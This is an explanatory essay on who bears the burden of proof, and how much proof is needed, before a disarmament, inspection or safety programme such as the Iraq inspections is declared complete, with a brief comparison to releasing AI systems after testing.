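# The burden of proof for declaring a disarmament, inspection or safety programme complete

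## What it means to certify that a programme is complete

In arms control, disease eradication and safety regulation, certification of completion is the formal finding that a programme has dealt with everything it had to remove, destroy or make safe. Certification may end economic sanctions and inspections, and allow neighbouring countries to plan their defences on the assumption that certain weapons no longer exist. Whoever signs the certificate asserts that nothing remains. Nobody can observe this directly, because an inspector can watch a shell burn or walk through an empty bunker but cannot see a whole country at once.

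Four inspection bodies recur in the history of this problem. From the end of the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and oversaw their destruction. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) took over that work under a Security Council resolution of December 1999 (UNMOVIC, *Basic facts*) and closed in February 2008 (Security Council Report, *Iraq (UNMOVIC)*, 2008). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, and it handled the nuclear inspections in Iraq. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that requires its member states, including Syria, to declare and destroy their chemical weapons.

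In 1997 the IAEA reported that it could give no absolute assurance that Iraq had declared everything in its nuclear programme, because some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to prove the absence of things that are easy to hide. The UK's Iraq Inquiry later reproduced this statement. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA and was by then head of UNMOVIC, explained in *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification in Arms Control* (2000) that inspectors cannot find every record and every piece of equipment in a large country with a large army and industry, so a "residue of unknowns" will remain. In this report, residual uncertainty means the doubt that remains after inspectors have made all practicable checks.

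### What a certificate covers

Two other kinds of statement look like certificates of completion and often pass for them.

One kind of certification is a report of work done. Celso Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, sent the Security Council an expert panel's review of the Iraqi inspections. UNSCOM had supervised or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, over 600 tonnes of chemical agent and some 4,000 tonnes of the ingredients for making more. To work out what remained, one would have to subtract these amounts from a reliable total, but the panel noted that UNSCOM's totals for the chemical programme rested on Iraq's own figures, which UNSCOM had not fully verified. Counts of effort don't show what remains either. When inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, the IAEA reported 139 inspections at some 106 locations in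 two months. How much those inspections prove depends on where the agency looked and what it could have missed.

The other is a finding of current compliance, which concerns what a state is doing now. Amorim's panel contrasted the starting assumptions of disarmament and monitoring. Disarmament begins from the belief that forbidden weapons exist and that inspectors must locate, account for and dispose of them, while monitoring tries to determine that no forbidden activity is under way. One finding can be true without the other, since a state that runs no weapons programme today may still have an old cache of weapons. If a state disposes of all its old weapons and later starts on a new one, that does not make the earlier certificate of disarmament false.

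Findings of compliance apply to a period and need to be renewed. The IAEA (2022) reports its conclusions about states every year. The most far-reaching is the broader conclusion, a finding that all nuclear material in a state, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities. Because it covers undeclared material, it presents the same difficulty as a certificate of completion, though the agency can reconsider it each year.

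Inspectors can search for old weapons and monitor for new ones during the same site visit, and the Security Council told UNMOVIC to combine the two tasks. The findings about old and new weapons still need separate evidence.

### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a state declares that it has 100 artillery shells filled with nerve agent. Inspectors go to the depot, count 100 shells, test the contents and destroy them all. The declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true, but the inspection doesn't show whether the state had another 20 shells that it didn't declare.

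The inspectors cannot tell from the depot whether the declaration is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out, because they would have found 100 shells there in either case. They need evidence from somewhere other than the list. They might read the factory's production log, trace invoices for empty casings, or work out how many shells the state could have filled with the agent it made.

Suppose the log shows that the state made 120 shells. The inspectors can then draw up a material balance, which compares what the state made or acquired with what it used, destroyed or still holds. The inspectors destroyed 100 shells, so 20 are unaccounted for. The state replies that its army fired those 20 in an exercise and threw away the paperwork, which does happen. If no available evidence confirms or refutes this, the 20 shells become an unresolved issue.

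Suppose the inspectors search 30 of the country's 40 depots, picked at random. If all 20 shells are in one depot, and the inspectors never overlook a shell in a depot they visit, they have a 30 in 40, or 75 per cent, chance of finding them. This is the detection probability, the chance that a search would find a hidden item if it were there. Finding nothing in such a search should reduce suspicion, but it does not eliminate it, and a search of depots cannot find shells hidden elsewhere, such as in a barn.

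Finding one undeclared shell in a barn would disprove a declaration's completeness, but checking the listed shells, whether there are 100 or 10,000, would not prove it. A complete declaration can also be incorrect. If sloppy bookkeeping leads a state to list 100 shells when it only ever had 95, its declaration is incorrect even though it omits nothing.

The pairing of "correctness" and "completeness" is fairly recent. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, former IAEA staff recall settling on the two terms in Blix's office, after debating whether one implied the other and deciding that it did not. Correctness meant that a state had what it said it had, while completeness also required that there be no undeclared material or activities. Their work in the early 1990s in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa,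 where they had to reconstruct 15 years of uranium enrichment from old operating records, had led them to make this distinction. The IAEA has also acknowledged that it cannot deal effectively with completeness unless the state co-operates to a high degree.

### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof is the rule that determines which party loses if a question stays unsettled, as it would if the 20 shells were never explained. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* quotes a definition from *Black's Law Dictionary* that fits the shells well, because it covers cases where there is no evidence or where the answer is "simply too difficult to find".

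Lawyers divide the burden of proof into the burden of production, which is the duty to bring evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if doubt remains once both sides have presented their evidence. The two can fall on different parties. *Key Points*, a summary of American evidence law, gives the example of self-defence. In some jurisdictions, the accused must first produce some evidence of having acted in self-defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

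An inspection regime could adopt the same arrangement by requiring the state to hand over its logs and make its officers available for interview, then granting the certificate unless the inspectors showed that the 20 shells still existed. Or it could place both burdens on the state and refuse the certificate until the state accounted for the shells. Given the same shells, log and story about the exercise, the state would receive the certificate under the first regime and be refused it under the second.

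The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the burden counts as met. Criminal courts in common-law countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. The IAEA accepts that absolute assurance is impossible and aims instead for "credible assurances", a phrase that doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be.

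In theory, who bears the burden of proof is a separate question from how much proof is required, but *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, a study of court rules, calls the distinction blurry. The two are also hard to separate in disarmament. If a state must prove with certainty that it is hiding nothing, no state will ever be certified, because nobody can be certain of an absence. If inspectors can refuse certification only when they are certain that a state is hiding something, almost every state will be certified, including some that are hiding a great deal. An argument over who bears the burden is therefore hard to assess until the parties also say what proof would meet it.

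### Two ways of being wrong

Since certainty is out of reach, any workable rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, and it can do so in two directions.

| | Something remains | Nothing remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Certificate granted** | **False certification.** The people within reach of the hidden weapons suffer, in neighbouring countries and often in the state itself. | Right decision |
| **Certificate withheld** | Right decision | **Wrongful withholding.** The state suffers for a fault it has already corrected, and under sanctions most of the cost falls on its population. |

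Blix was warning about false certification when he said that cosmetic verification may lull governments into unfounded confidence. He thought cosmetic inspection was worse than none, presumably because a government that has received no assurance stays on its guard. He also described the harm of the opposite error, in a country that sanctions and war had thrown "back to misery".

Wrongly withholding certification can also deter other states from disarming, because a government considering it will want to know whether anyone will believe it afterwards. Robert Kelley, who took part in inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, lists among his lessons in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that successful denuclearization may not win universal acceptance. His starkest example is Iraq, where by his account the nuclear programme had been gone since the early 1990s when the invasion came in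 2003.

Wrongly withholding a certificate is also less likely to be noticed than wrongly granting one. A false certificate may come to light when someone finds a hidden shell, but wrongful withholding can go on for years without any event that exposes it, because repeated searches would also be expected to find nothing if the state had hidden its weapons well.

Given the same evidence, a stricter standard makes false certification rarer but wrongly withheld certification more common. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but only up to a point. The IAEA told the Security Council in 1997 that its investigation of Iraq's past nuclear programme had reached diminishing returns, but added, as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, that it was not "closing the books". When further inspection adds little evidence, someone has to choose which error to risk.

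### Who reports and who decides

In most international regimes, inspectors gather evidence and report how much doubt remains, and a separate body decides whether that much doubt is tolerable. In Iraq, UNSCOM and the IAEA carried out the inspections, but the Security Council kept the power to decide that the work was complete, and lifting the ban on Iraqi oil exports depended on that decision. Blix said that inspectors estimate how large the residue is and the Council determines how many question marks it will accept. Amorim's panel, borrowing the IAEA's wording, called the acceptable extent of uncertainty "a policy judgement". National regulation often works in a similar way, with engineers or outside assessors reporting to an authority that grants or refuses the licence.

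There is good reason to separate the technical finding from the decision to end sanctions. Chemists, accountants and statisticians can estimate how likely it is that 20 shells still exist. But whether a country can live with that likelihood depends on the effects of a hidden shell and of another year of sanctions, and a chemist has no special authority on how to weigh them. An inspector whose report automatically ended sanctions would also come under heavy pressure over its wording.

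The division between inspectors and the political body is not strict. Inspectors decide which gaps to pursue, and so influence what the political body regards as a gap. UNSCOM, for example, concentrated on a list of priority issues and set aside others, such as weapons research and procurement. Political bodies may also have reasons for delay that no inspector could resolve. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that Iraqi officials often complained that inspectors would want more whatever Iraq did, and that the inspections were a pretext for prolonging sanctions. UNMOVIC did not endorse the complaint, but it concluded that requiring a country to prove a negative is a recipe for "unending inspections".

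### Why AI release raises a similar question

Before releasing an AI system, a company usually tests it for dangerous behaviour, such as helping a user build a weapon, and tries to correct what it finds. Its testers can try far fewer requests than the public will make after release. Good test results are direct evidence about the requests the testers tried. Releasing the system as safe also requires a judgement about how it will respond to requests they did not try, much as certifying disarmament requires a judgement about depots that nobody visited.

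So somebody must settle whether the company has to show that the system is safe or its critics have to show that it is dangerous, how strong the evidence must be, and who makes the final decision. Here too, a wrong decision could expose the public to a dangerous system or deny it a useful one that was safe. Engineers in other hazardous industries already present such evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The use and setting matter more for an AI system than for the shells, because a system that is safe as a customer-service assistant may be dangerous once someone gives it access to a laboratory, whereas a shell that inspectors have destroyed is harmless everywhere.

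## Who has to prove it

The burden of proof decides cases like that of the 20 missing shells, but drafters of disarmament rules seldom specify who bears it. None of the three main Security Council resolutions on Iraq's disarmament contains the phrase "burden of proof". Readers have to infer who bore it from what would have happened to the sanctions if the Council had never reached a decision.

### The rule for Iraq

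*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) set the cease-fire terms after the Gulf War. It gave Iraq 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and anything usable for nuclear weapons. Iraq also had to accept that these items would be destroyed, removed or made harmless "under international supervision". The ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would end only when the Security Council had approved a compensation scheme for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had done all this.

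The ban had no expiry date, so it would stay in force through any doubt or deadlock. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto a decision to lift it, so one unconvinced government among them was enough to keep it. If the Council had instead set the ban to expire after two years unless inspectors found forbidden weapons, the burden would have fallen on the inspectors, even with the same declarations and inspections.

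Supervised destruction also produces evidence, because inspectors who watch a warhead being cut up have their own record of it. Iraq made its first declaration on 18 April 1991, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. That summer, by its own later account, it destroyed bombs, warheads, chemical and biological agents and missiles with no inspectors present. Iraq said it wanted to get rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process". If so, it badly miscalculated. According to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), working out how much Iraq had destroyed, and when, became one of UNSCOM's major problems, and Iraq said that most of the paperwork was gone too.

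Iraqi officials sometimes argued that the burden of proof lay with the inspectors. They said that if Iraq had nothing more to declare and the inspectors could not prove otherwise, the inspectors had to conclude that nothing remained, much as a court acquits when the prosecution has no evidence. Blix called this persuasive but misleading. He said the Council had asked Iraq to show, through declarations, openness and full co-operation, that it had neutralised its programmes, and that nobody was trying to establish guilt.

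His reply is strongest for weapons that everyone agreed had once existed. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own citizens, and it is reasonable to presume that a stockpile still exists until someone shows what became of it. The presumption is much weaker for weapons that nobody has shown a state ever had, and a state that never built a weapon has no records of destroying it. UNMOVIC faced this problem in judging the four years from the end of 1998, when no UN weapons inspectors were in Iraq. Iraq declared that it had done nothing forbidden in that time. UNMOVIC held that this declaration also needed supporting evidence, but accepted that it would have to tackle these questions differently from the older ones.

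By 1999 critics of UNSCOM were also complaining that Iraq could not tell what would satisfy the inspectors. They thought it had little reason to co-operate if it could not "see the light at the end of the tunnel", as the Chinese representative Qin Huasun put it, quoted by the Arms Control Association. In *Resolution 1284 (1999)* the Council left the burden on Iraq but required the inspectors to list the key remaining disarmament tasks. What each task required of Iraq had to be "clearly defined and precise".

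The Council also offered a smaller reward that did not depend on a full accounting. If the inspectors reported that Iraq had "cooperated in all respects" for 120 days, with progress on the key tasks, the Council intended to suspend most civilian sanctions for a renewable period of 120 days. The default again worked against Iraq, because the suspension would end on the fifth working day after either inspection chief reported that Iraq was not co-operating fully, unless the Council decided otherwise. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* pointed out that the Council had put off defining the "key remaining disarmament tasks" and co-operation "in all respects".

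Inspectors did not return for almost three years. In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which found Iraq already in material breach of its obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply and demanded a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" within 30 days. The Council had asked for what amounted to an inventory in 1991, but it now wanted an account of all aspects of the weapons programmes, along with any chemical, biological or nuclear work that Iraq considered unrelated to weapons. It also warned that false statements or omissions in the declaration, and failure to co-operate, would be a further material breach.

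Iraq delivered its declaration on 7 December, and Blix gave the Council his first assessment on 19 December, in a briefing that the Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19* (2002) reproduces. UNMOVIC could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's statement that it had no such weapons. In a few cases, such as anthrax, the inspectors had information that appeared to contradict Iraq's account. But most issues stayed open simply because Iraq had not supported its statements with evidence. Blix said it would help to have documents, testimony from people who had taken part, or physical evidence such as destroyed warheads.

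On the same day the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, said that the gaps in the declaration amounted to "another material breach", according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. The burden of proof alone can't justify that finding. If Iraq has to show that it has disarmed, an unsupported account is a good reason to refuse the certificate, but it doesn't prove that Iraq left something out, since there may have been nothing more to declare. Powell could have answered that the Council had ordered full co-operation and that a state which withholds evidence isn't co-operating, but this assumes that Iraq had the evidence. The Council had not settled the consequences of a breach either. When it adopted the resolution, its members still disagreed over which violations might justify military action, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*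 (2002).

UNMOVIC set out its understanding of the rule in its working document on unresolved issues, dated 6 March 2003. It held that Iraq should declare its forbidden activities and items and supply evidence that UNMOVIC could verify. The staff had sorted about 100 unresolved issues into 29 clusters, and they suggested what Iraq could do to resolve each cluster. They read the "clearly defined and precise" clause as protecting Iraq against "moving of the goalposts", meaning new demands for evidence after Iraq had met the first ones. The invasion began two weeks after that date, so Iraq had almost no time to use the most specific guidance it ever received, though it had caused much of the delay itself by keeping inspectors out until late 2002.

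### Reactors and submarines

Safety regulators usually place the burden of proof on whoever wants permission. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and opponents can contest its application at a hearing. The NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* places the burden on the applicant or whoever is asking for an order, unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (Federal Register, 2025) rescinded several of the NRC's procedural rules, but not this one.

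Opponents still have to make an initial case before the company has to answer them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.1117 Burden of proof* (2010) covers certain hearings about storing spent reactor fuel. It places the "ultimate burden of proof (risk of non-persuasion)" on the applicant, but requires anyone who asks for a full adjudicatory hearing to show that one should be held.

The opponents' smaller burden can matter a great deal in practice. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) proposed that participants argue more of the merits in their first filings, so that the commission could generally finish hearings within 8 to 14 months. Hearings on the evidence now generally begin after the NRC's staff have completed their review, but under the proposal they would begin as soon as practicable after the presiding officer accepted an objection for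 hearing. Opponents might then have to make their case with less of the staff's analysis, while the company would still know its own design better than anyone.

The US Navy has a stricter rule for its submarines. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme, which covers the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and let the crew recover from flooding. The Navy will not certify a submarine without "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact about the work, based on observations, measurements or tests, that someone else can verify. A welder's good reputation does not count as evidence, and a shipyard that has lost the inspection record for a weld can't argue that the weld is probably sound.

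The SUBSAFE rule is easy to admire, though, partly because an honest shipyard can nearly always meet it. The shipyard can usually inspect a weld again, but a state that has lost the record of a shell's destruction has no shell left to test. Shipyards and reactor companies also know from the start that they will have to prove their case, so they can collect evidence as they build. Iraq's weapons makers had no such reason to keep records for a future inspector. Failure also did more harm in Iraq's case. A company that fails to persuade the NRC loses a project, and an uncertified submarine stays in port, whereas Iraq's failure to persuade the Council kept a whole population under sanctions.

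### The Challenger launch

The burden of proof can also shift without a change in the rules. The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers described one such case in its 1986 report on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA normally expected its contractors to show that their hardware was ready before a flight. Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints relied on rubber O-rings to hold in hot gas. On the evening before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers warned NASA in a teleconference that the cold might stop the rings from sealing. The company recommended against launching with the rings below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

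The engineers' evidence was suggestive but far from conclusive. Hot gas had leaked past the rings on that coldest flight, but it had also leaked on a flight at 75 degrees. NASA managers challenged the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's managers asked to confer privately, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

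Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that they had been required to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, the reverse of the usual position. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, who had at first opposed the launch, testified that they had found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, and could not. NASA's managers denied pressing the company to change its mind.

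Nobody could show that the rings would seal in such cold, so under the usual burden of proving a launch safe, the same data would have stopped this one. That burden still applied formally. NASA asked for Thiokol's written recommendation, and a Thiokol manager signed it. But by then the people on the call had spent the evening asking whether the engineers could prove their fears were justified.

### Why the inspected party usually carries the burden

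The most common argument for putting the burden on the inspected party is that it holds the evidence. While the Council was still discussing what became resolution 1441, Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that Iraq should have to explain the discrepancies in its declarations, and that inspectors should not have to find what it had hidden in a country larger than California. Events in 1995 support his argument. Hussein Kamal, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, defected to Jordan that August. Iraq then handed over boxes of weapons records, stored on his chicken farm, that UNSCOM had not found in four years of inspections.

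Even an honest state whose records really are gone knows more than the inspectors do. It can name the officers who destroyed the shells and point to the pit where they did it. This may not convince the inspectors, who have little reason to trust officers whose government has lied before. A pit of fragments also may not show how many shells went into it, and chemicals poured into the ground are even harder to measure. The argument from who holds the evidence justifies asking this state for whatever it has left, but not treating the missing records as though the state were withholding them.

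The reason the records are missing should also matter. Courts often draw an unfavourable inference when a party has deliberately destroyed evidence, and inspectors can reasonably doubt a state that burned its files to mislead them. The same inference is not justified when an army routinely throws out old exercise logs. Even deliberate destruction does not prove that a state still has weapons, because it may have burned its files to hide what it used to have. Iraq concealed a great deal in the early 1990s, yet its 2002 claim to have no weapons of mass destruction turned out to be largely true.

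A second argument is that the inspected state controls access. Blix pointed out that Iraq kept full executive power throughout the inspections and could at any time deny or delay access to sites, documents or people. The inspectors were unarmed and could only complain. If they also had to prove that weapons remained, a state could win by denying access, and its case would look stronger the more effectively it obstructed them.

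This argument holds up better in the case of the honest state without records, because a government that has lost its records can still open its depots. However, it supports only a duty to let the inspectors in and answer their questions. Once the state has done both, its control over access is no longer a reason to decide against it, even if the 20 shells are still unexplained.

The third argument is about incentives. If the inspectors bear the burden, a government that wants to keep some weapons has good reason to hide them well and say nothing. Putting the burden on the state is supposed to remove the advantage of hiding them. Blix thought that relief from sanctions should be worth far more to Iraq than any remnants of its old programmes. But the incentive works only if disarming brings that relief, and an honest state that cannot meet the burden stays under sanctions just as a cheating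 one does. This was the point of Qin's remark about the tunnel. It is also a good reason to reward co-operation, which an honest state can offer even if its files have been lost or destroyed.

All three arguments strongly support giving the state the burden of producing evidence. They give weaker support for also giving it the burden of persuasion, which means it loses whenever doubt remains. The better argument for the burden of persuasion is that known weapons are presumed to still exist and could do harm. This argument applies to honest states too, but only for weapons that someone has reason to think existed.

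### When the burden shifts back

Defenders of the rule can reply that the state doesn't have to carry the burden of proof indefinitely. The inspectors specify what evidence would resolve an issue, and once the state supplies it, they must either show what is wrong with it or close the issue. In the case of the 20 shells, they might ask for separate interviews with two officers who took part in the exercise, and for fragments from the firing range. If the officers' accounts agree and the fragments match, the inspectors cannot keep the issue open just because the state has no fuel receipts for the trucks. They would need a positive reason to think the shells survived.

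This is what the "clearly defined and precise" clause would have meant in practice, on UNMOVIC's reading. UNMOVIC found that it was usually easy to describe an issue but often hard to list every way in which Iraq might resolve it. A short list could shut out an honest state whose good evidence nobody had thought to include. A dishonest state could also learn from the list exactly what to forge, so the evidence has to be something inspectors can check, not merely something that matches the description. Blix's promise not to ask Iraq for anything "undoable" helps the honest state, provided that inspectors will consider substitute evidence.

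Some honest states will have no substitutes to offer either. UNMOVIC suggested that its reinforced monitoring might "provide compensation and confidence" for issues that could not be resolved satisfactorily. Although monitoring cannot show what happened to the old shells, it can make it harder for the state to use them or make more undetected.

If the burden shifts back, inspectors need a way to reopen an issue when they learn something new. The NRC's 2026 proposal includes a date for closing the record, after which an opponent's new objection would have to meet a stricter test intended to admit only critical issues. Under a similar rule, inspectors could still have rejected Iraq's denials about biological weapons. Iraq had concealed its programme from the start, but by early 1995 UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence of it, and that July Iraq admitted producing biological agents on a large scale.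 UNSCOM could have reopened the issue under almost any test, as long as its inspectors were still in the country and had the right to inspect.

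## How much proof is enough

An authority deciding whether to grant a certificate can start by comparing the harm each choice would do if it were wrong. Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the programme is complete. Let F be the harm from false certification and W the harm from wrongful withholding, both measured in the same unit, such as money, lives or years of hardship.

Granting the certificate does harm only if something remains. The probability of that is 1 − p, so the expected cost of certifying, meaning the average over many similar cases, is (1 − p) × F. Refusing does harm only if nothing remains, so its expected cost is p × W. Certifying is the better choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × W, which rearranges to:

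p > F / (F + W)

Suppose a wrongful refusal would do harm W and a false certificate would do fifty times as much. The authority should then certify only if the probability of completeness is above 50/51, or about 0.98. A probability of 0.95 would not be enough, because the expected harm would be 0.05 × 50W, or 2.5W, from certifying and only 0.95W from refusing. If the two errors were equally harmful, the threshold would fall to 0.5.

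Only the ratio of F to W matters. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) points out that the high stakes in criminal trials, which people often cite to justify the strict standard, also make wrongful acquittals worse. Similarly, someone who argues that nerve gas is so terrible that we need near certainty has considered only F. W is also large if the alternative is another decade of sanctions on a whole population.

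F also depends on what the inspectors have missed. Suppose wrongful withholding does 1 unit of harm, leftover shells would do 2 and a leftover nuclear bomb would do 100. With a 10 per cent chance of shells and a 0.5 per cent chance of a bomb, the expected harm is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 from certifying and about 0.9 from refusing, so the authority should certify. If the chance of a bomb rises to 1 per cent, p hardly changes, but the expected harm from certifying rises to 1.2 and the authority should refuse. A single probability of completeness can therefore mislead when some possible leftovers are far more harmful than others.

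### When to wait for more evidence

The authority can also put off the decision and keep looking. This makes sense only if new evidence could change what it does and a better decision would be worth the extra search and the delay.

If 1,000 states each have a 96 per cent chance of having disarmed completely, about 960 have done so and 40 have not. If the harm of wrongly certifying a state (F) is fifty times the harm of wrongly refusing one (W), the threshold for certification is 0.98, and the authority refuses them all. It therefore wrongly refuses about 960 states, for a total harm of 960W.

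Now suppose the authority first searches each state, with a 75 per cent chance of finding any hidden weapons. The searches expose 30 of the 40 states that still have some. Inspectors find nothing in the other 970, of which 960, or about 99 per cent, really are complete, so the authority certifies all 970. Ten of those certificates are false and do 500W of harm in total, 460W less than refusing everyone would. If W stands for ten years of undeserved sanctions and the search takes one year, the delay does 96W of harm to the honest states. The search is well worth it unless the inspections themselves are very expensive.

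A search with only a 20 per cent chance of finding hidden weapons would expose 8 of the 40 states. About 97 per cent of the remaining 992 would be complete, which is still below the threshold, so the authority would refuse to certify any of them, as it would have done without a search. The search might still be worthwhile, since inspectors could destroy what they found. In this example, a clean result can change the decision only if the search has a better than 52 per cent chance of finding hidden weapons.

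The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, did a similar calculation in 1991 for flights over the Soviet Union to look for banned missile launchers. OTA's *Verification Technologies* assumed a 70 per cent chance that the Soviets had 5 illegal launchers and a 5 per cent chance that they had 50. Each launcher that stayed hidden would cost the United States $500 million, and each one it found and countered would cost $200 million. Without flights, the expected cost was $3 billion. With 200 flights, which cost $10 million in total, it fell to about $2.2 billion.

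If there were five launchers, the flights had only an 18 per cent chance of finding any. They were still worth making, because they were cheap and a launcher the Americans knew about did less harm. The analysts had made up the inputs for illustration, and they warned that other reasonable assumptions could reverse the result. They had also assumed that finding one launcher would expose the rest, which made the flights look more useful.

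Another advantage of waiting is that an authority can more easily grant a certificate later than take one back. If the Security Council lifts sanctions, for example, it needs a new vote to restore them, which any permanent member can veto. It's reasonable to give this difference some weight when better evidence is on its way.

One more year of sanctions will nearly always seem a small harm compared with F, so an authority that makes this comparison every year can end up incurring the whole of W without ever deciding to. It should instead compare the harm of another year of sanctions with what another year of inspection is likely to reveal. Once the IAEA had reported diminishing returns from investigating Iraq's past nuclear programme, the likely gain from another year was small. Disease-eradication programmes reduce the problem of repeated delay by fixing a waiting period in advance.

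### Legal standards on the same scale

Each legal standard implies a ratio between F and W, although courts don't write down either value. In the table, the claim to be proved is that a programme is complete.

| Standard of proof | Probability it might stand for | Ratio of F to W that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence, the usual standard in American civil cases | More than 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
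| Clear and convincing evidence, for some civil cases with graver consequences | About 0.75 | 3 to 1 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No agreed figure; 0.95 is one reading | 19 to 1 |

The figures in the lower two rows are rough. Kaplow says that people only loosely associate clear and convincing evidence with 75 per cent, and that they attach a wide range of probabilities, notably below 100 per cent, to proof beyond reasonable doubt. But small differences near the top of the scale matter a great deal. He thinks prosecutors might often be able to meet a 95 per cent standard, but could not meet one of 99 or 99.99 per cent in most cases. If the criminal standard is 95 per cent, a certificate that would do fifty times as much harm if false as a wrongful refusal would do requires stronger proof than a criminal conviction.

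Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argued that the civil standard is better understood as a ratio of probabilities than as a fixed number, so that the court compares each side's account with the other's. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the army fired the 20 missing shells in an exercise, a 20 per cent chance that an officer hid them, and a 50 per cent chance of some explanation that nobody has thought of. The state's account would win under this test, although it is more likely to be false than true. That may be a sensible way to settle a lawsuit, where the court has to choose between two parties, but it is a poor way to certify disarmament, because if the shells still exist, they endanger the neighbours whether or not anyone guessed how they survived.

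Kaplow's own criticism applies to any fixed probability. He compares courts to doctors who operate whenever a patient is more than 50 per cent likely to have a disease, without asking how much surgery would help a sick patient or hurt a healthy one. The formula avoids this mistake because it includes F and W, but it does not address Kaplow's deeper complaint that a standard of proof changes what people do before they reach a court. If courts punish on weaker evidence, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless acts that might look bad, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. The best standard depends on how many acts of each kind it would prevent, which has little to do with how likely a particular defendant is to be guilty.

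The standard of proof for certifying disarmament also affects whether states disarm. Suppose that under a lenient standard 20 states disarm fully and apply for certificates, while 2 apply with weapons still hidden. Under a stricter standard, 15 of the 20 decide that disarming isn't worth the trouble, but the 2 cheats still apply. As a result, 15 more states keep their weapons, and the share of honest applicants falls from 91 to 71 per cent, so the authority has to be more suspicious of each one.

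In reality, a strict standard might scare off the cheats instead. There is little evidence either way, since few states have given up a weapons programme. Kaplow similarly admits that the data his approach needs to set the best standard for a particular area of law are not readily available.

He thinks likelihoods come closer to being the right test for licences, which mostly govern what the holder may do next. Even there, regulators consider more than the probability. A drug agency may approve a medicine that helps fewer than half of patients if those patients improve dramatically and the side effects are mild. Certifying disarmament is partly like granting a licence, because it determines whether sanctions and inspections continue. But other governments are watching, so the authority can't treat the case as a one-off.

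### Can inspectors leave the value judgement to others?

Whoever sets the threshold has to judge how bad each error would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid making such judgements themselves. He reasoned that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, and that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence was strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

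If Rudner is right, an inspector who reports that a country has no chemical weapons has already weighed, perhaps without noticing, the harm of certifying a country that still has them against the harm of refusing to certify one that doesn't.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. In one of his examples, a batch of polio vaccine might contain live virus, and a doctor deciding whether to inject a child should demand more assurance than a vet deciding whether to inject a monkey. A probability is more useful to them than a single verdict on the vaccine because each can apply a different threshold to it.

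Jeffrey's division of labour, in which inspectors report a probability and governments decide whether it is high enough, is attractive in disarmament because governments disagree about how bad each kind of error would be. If inspectors report a probability of 0.9 that a state has disarmed, any government that thinks a false certificate is less than nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal should vote to certify. A neighbour within missile range might think it a hundred times as bad and vote against. The two governments can disagree without accusing the inspectors of bias. The 1999 UN panel's remark that acceptable uncertainty is a policy judgement fits this division of labour.

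Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.9, and must have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough. His objection is less damaging than it sounds, since people can hold a degree of belief without first proving that it is the right one. The more practical difficulty comes earlier, when inspectors turn what they find into data. A chemist testing a swab from an empty bunker has to choose how faint a trace counts as nerve agent. Lowering the cut-off produces more false alarms but misses fewer real traces, and the choice affects any probability the inspectors report.

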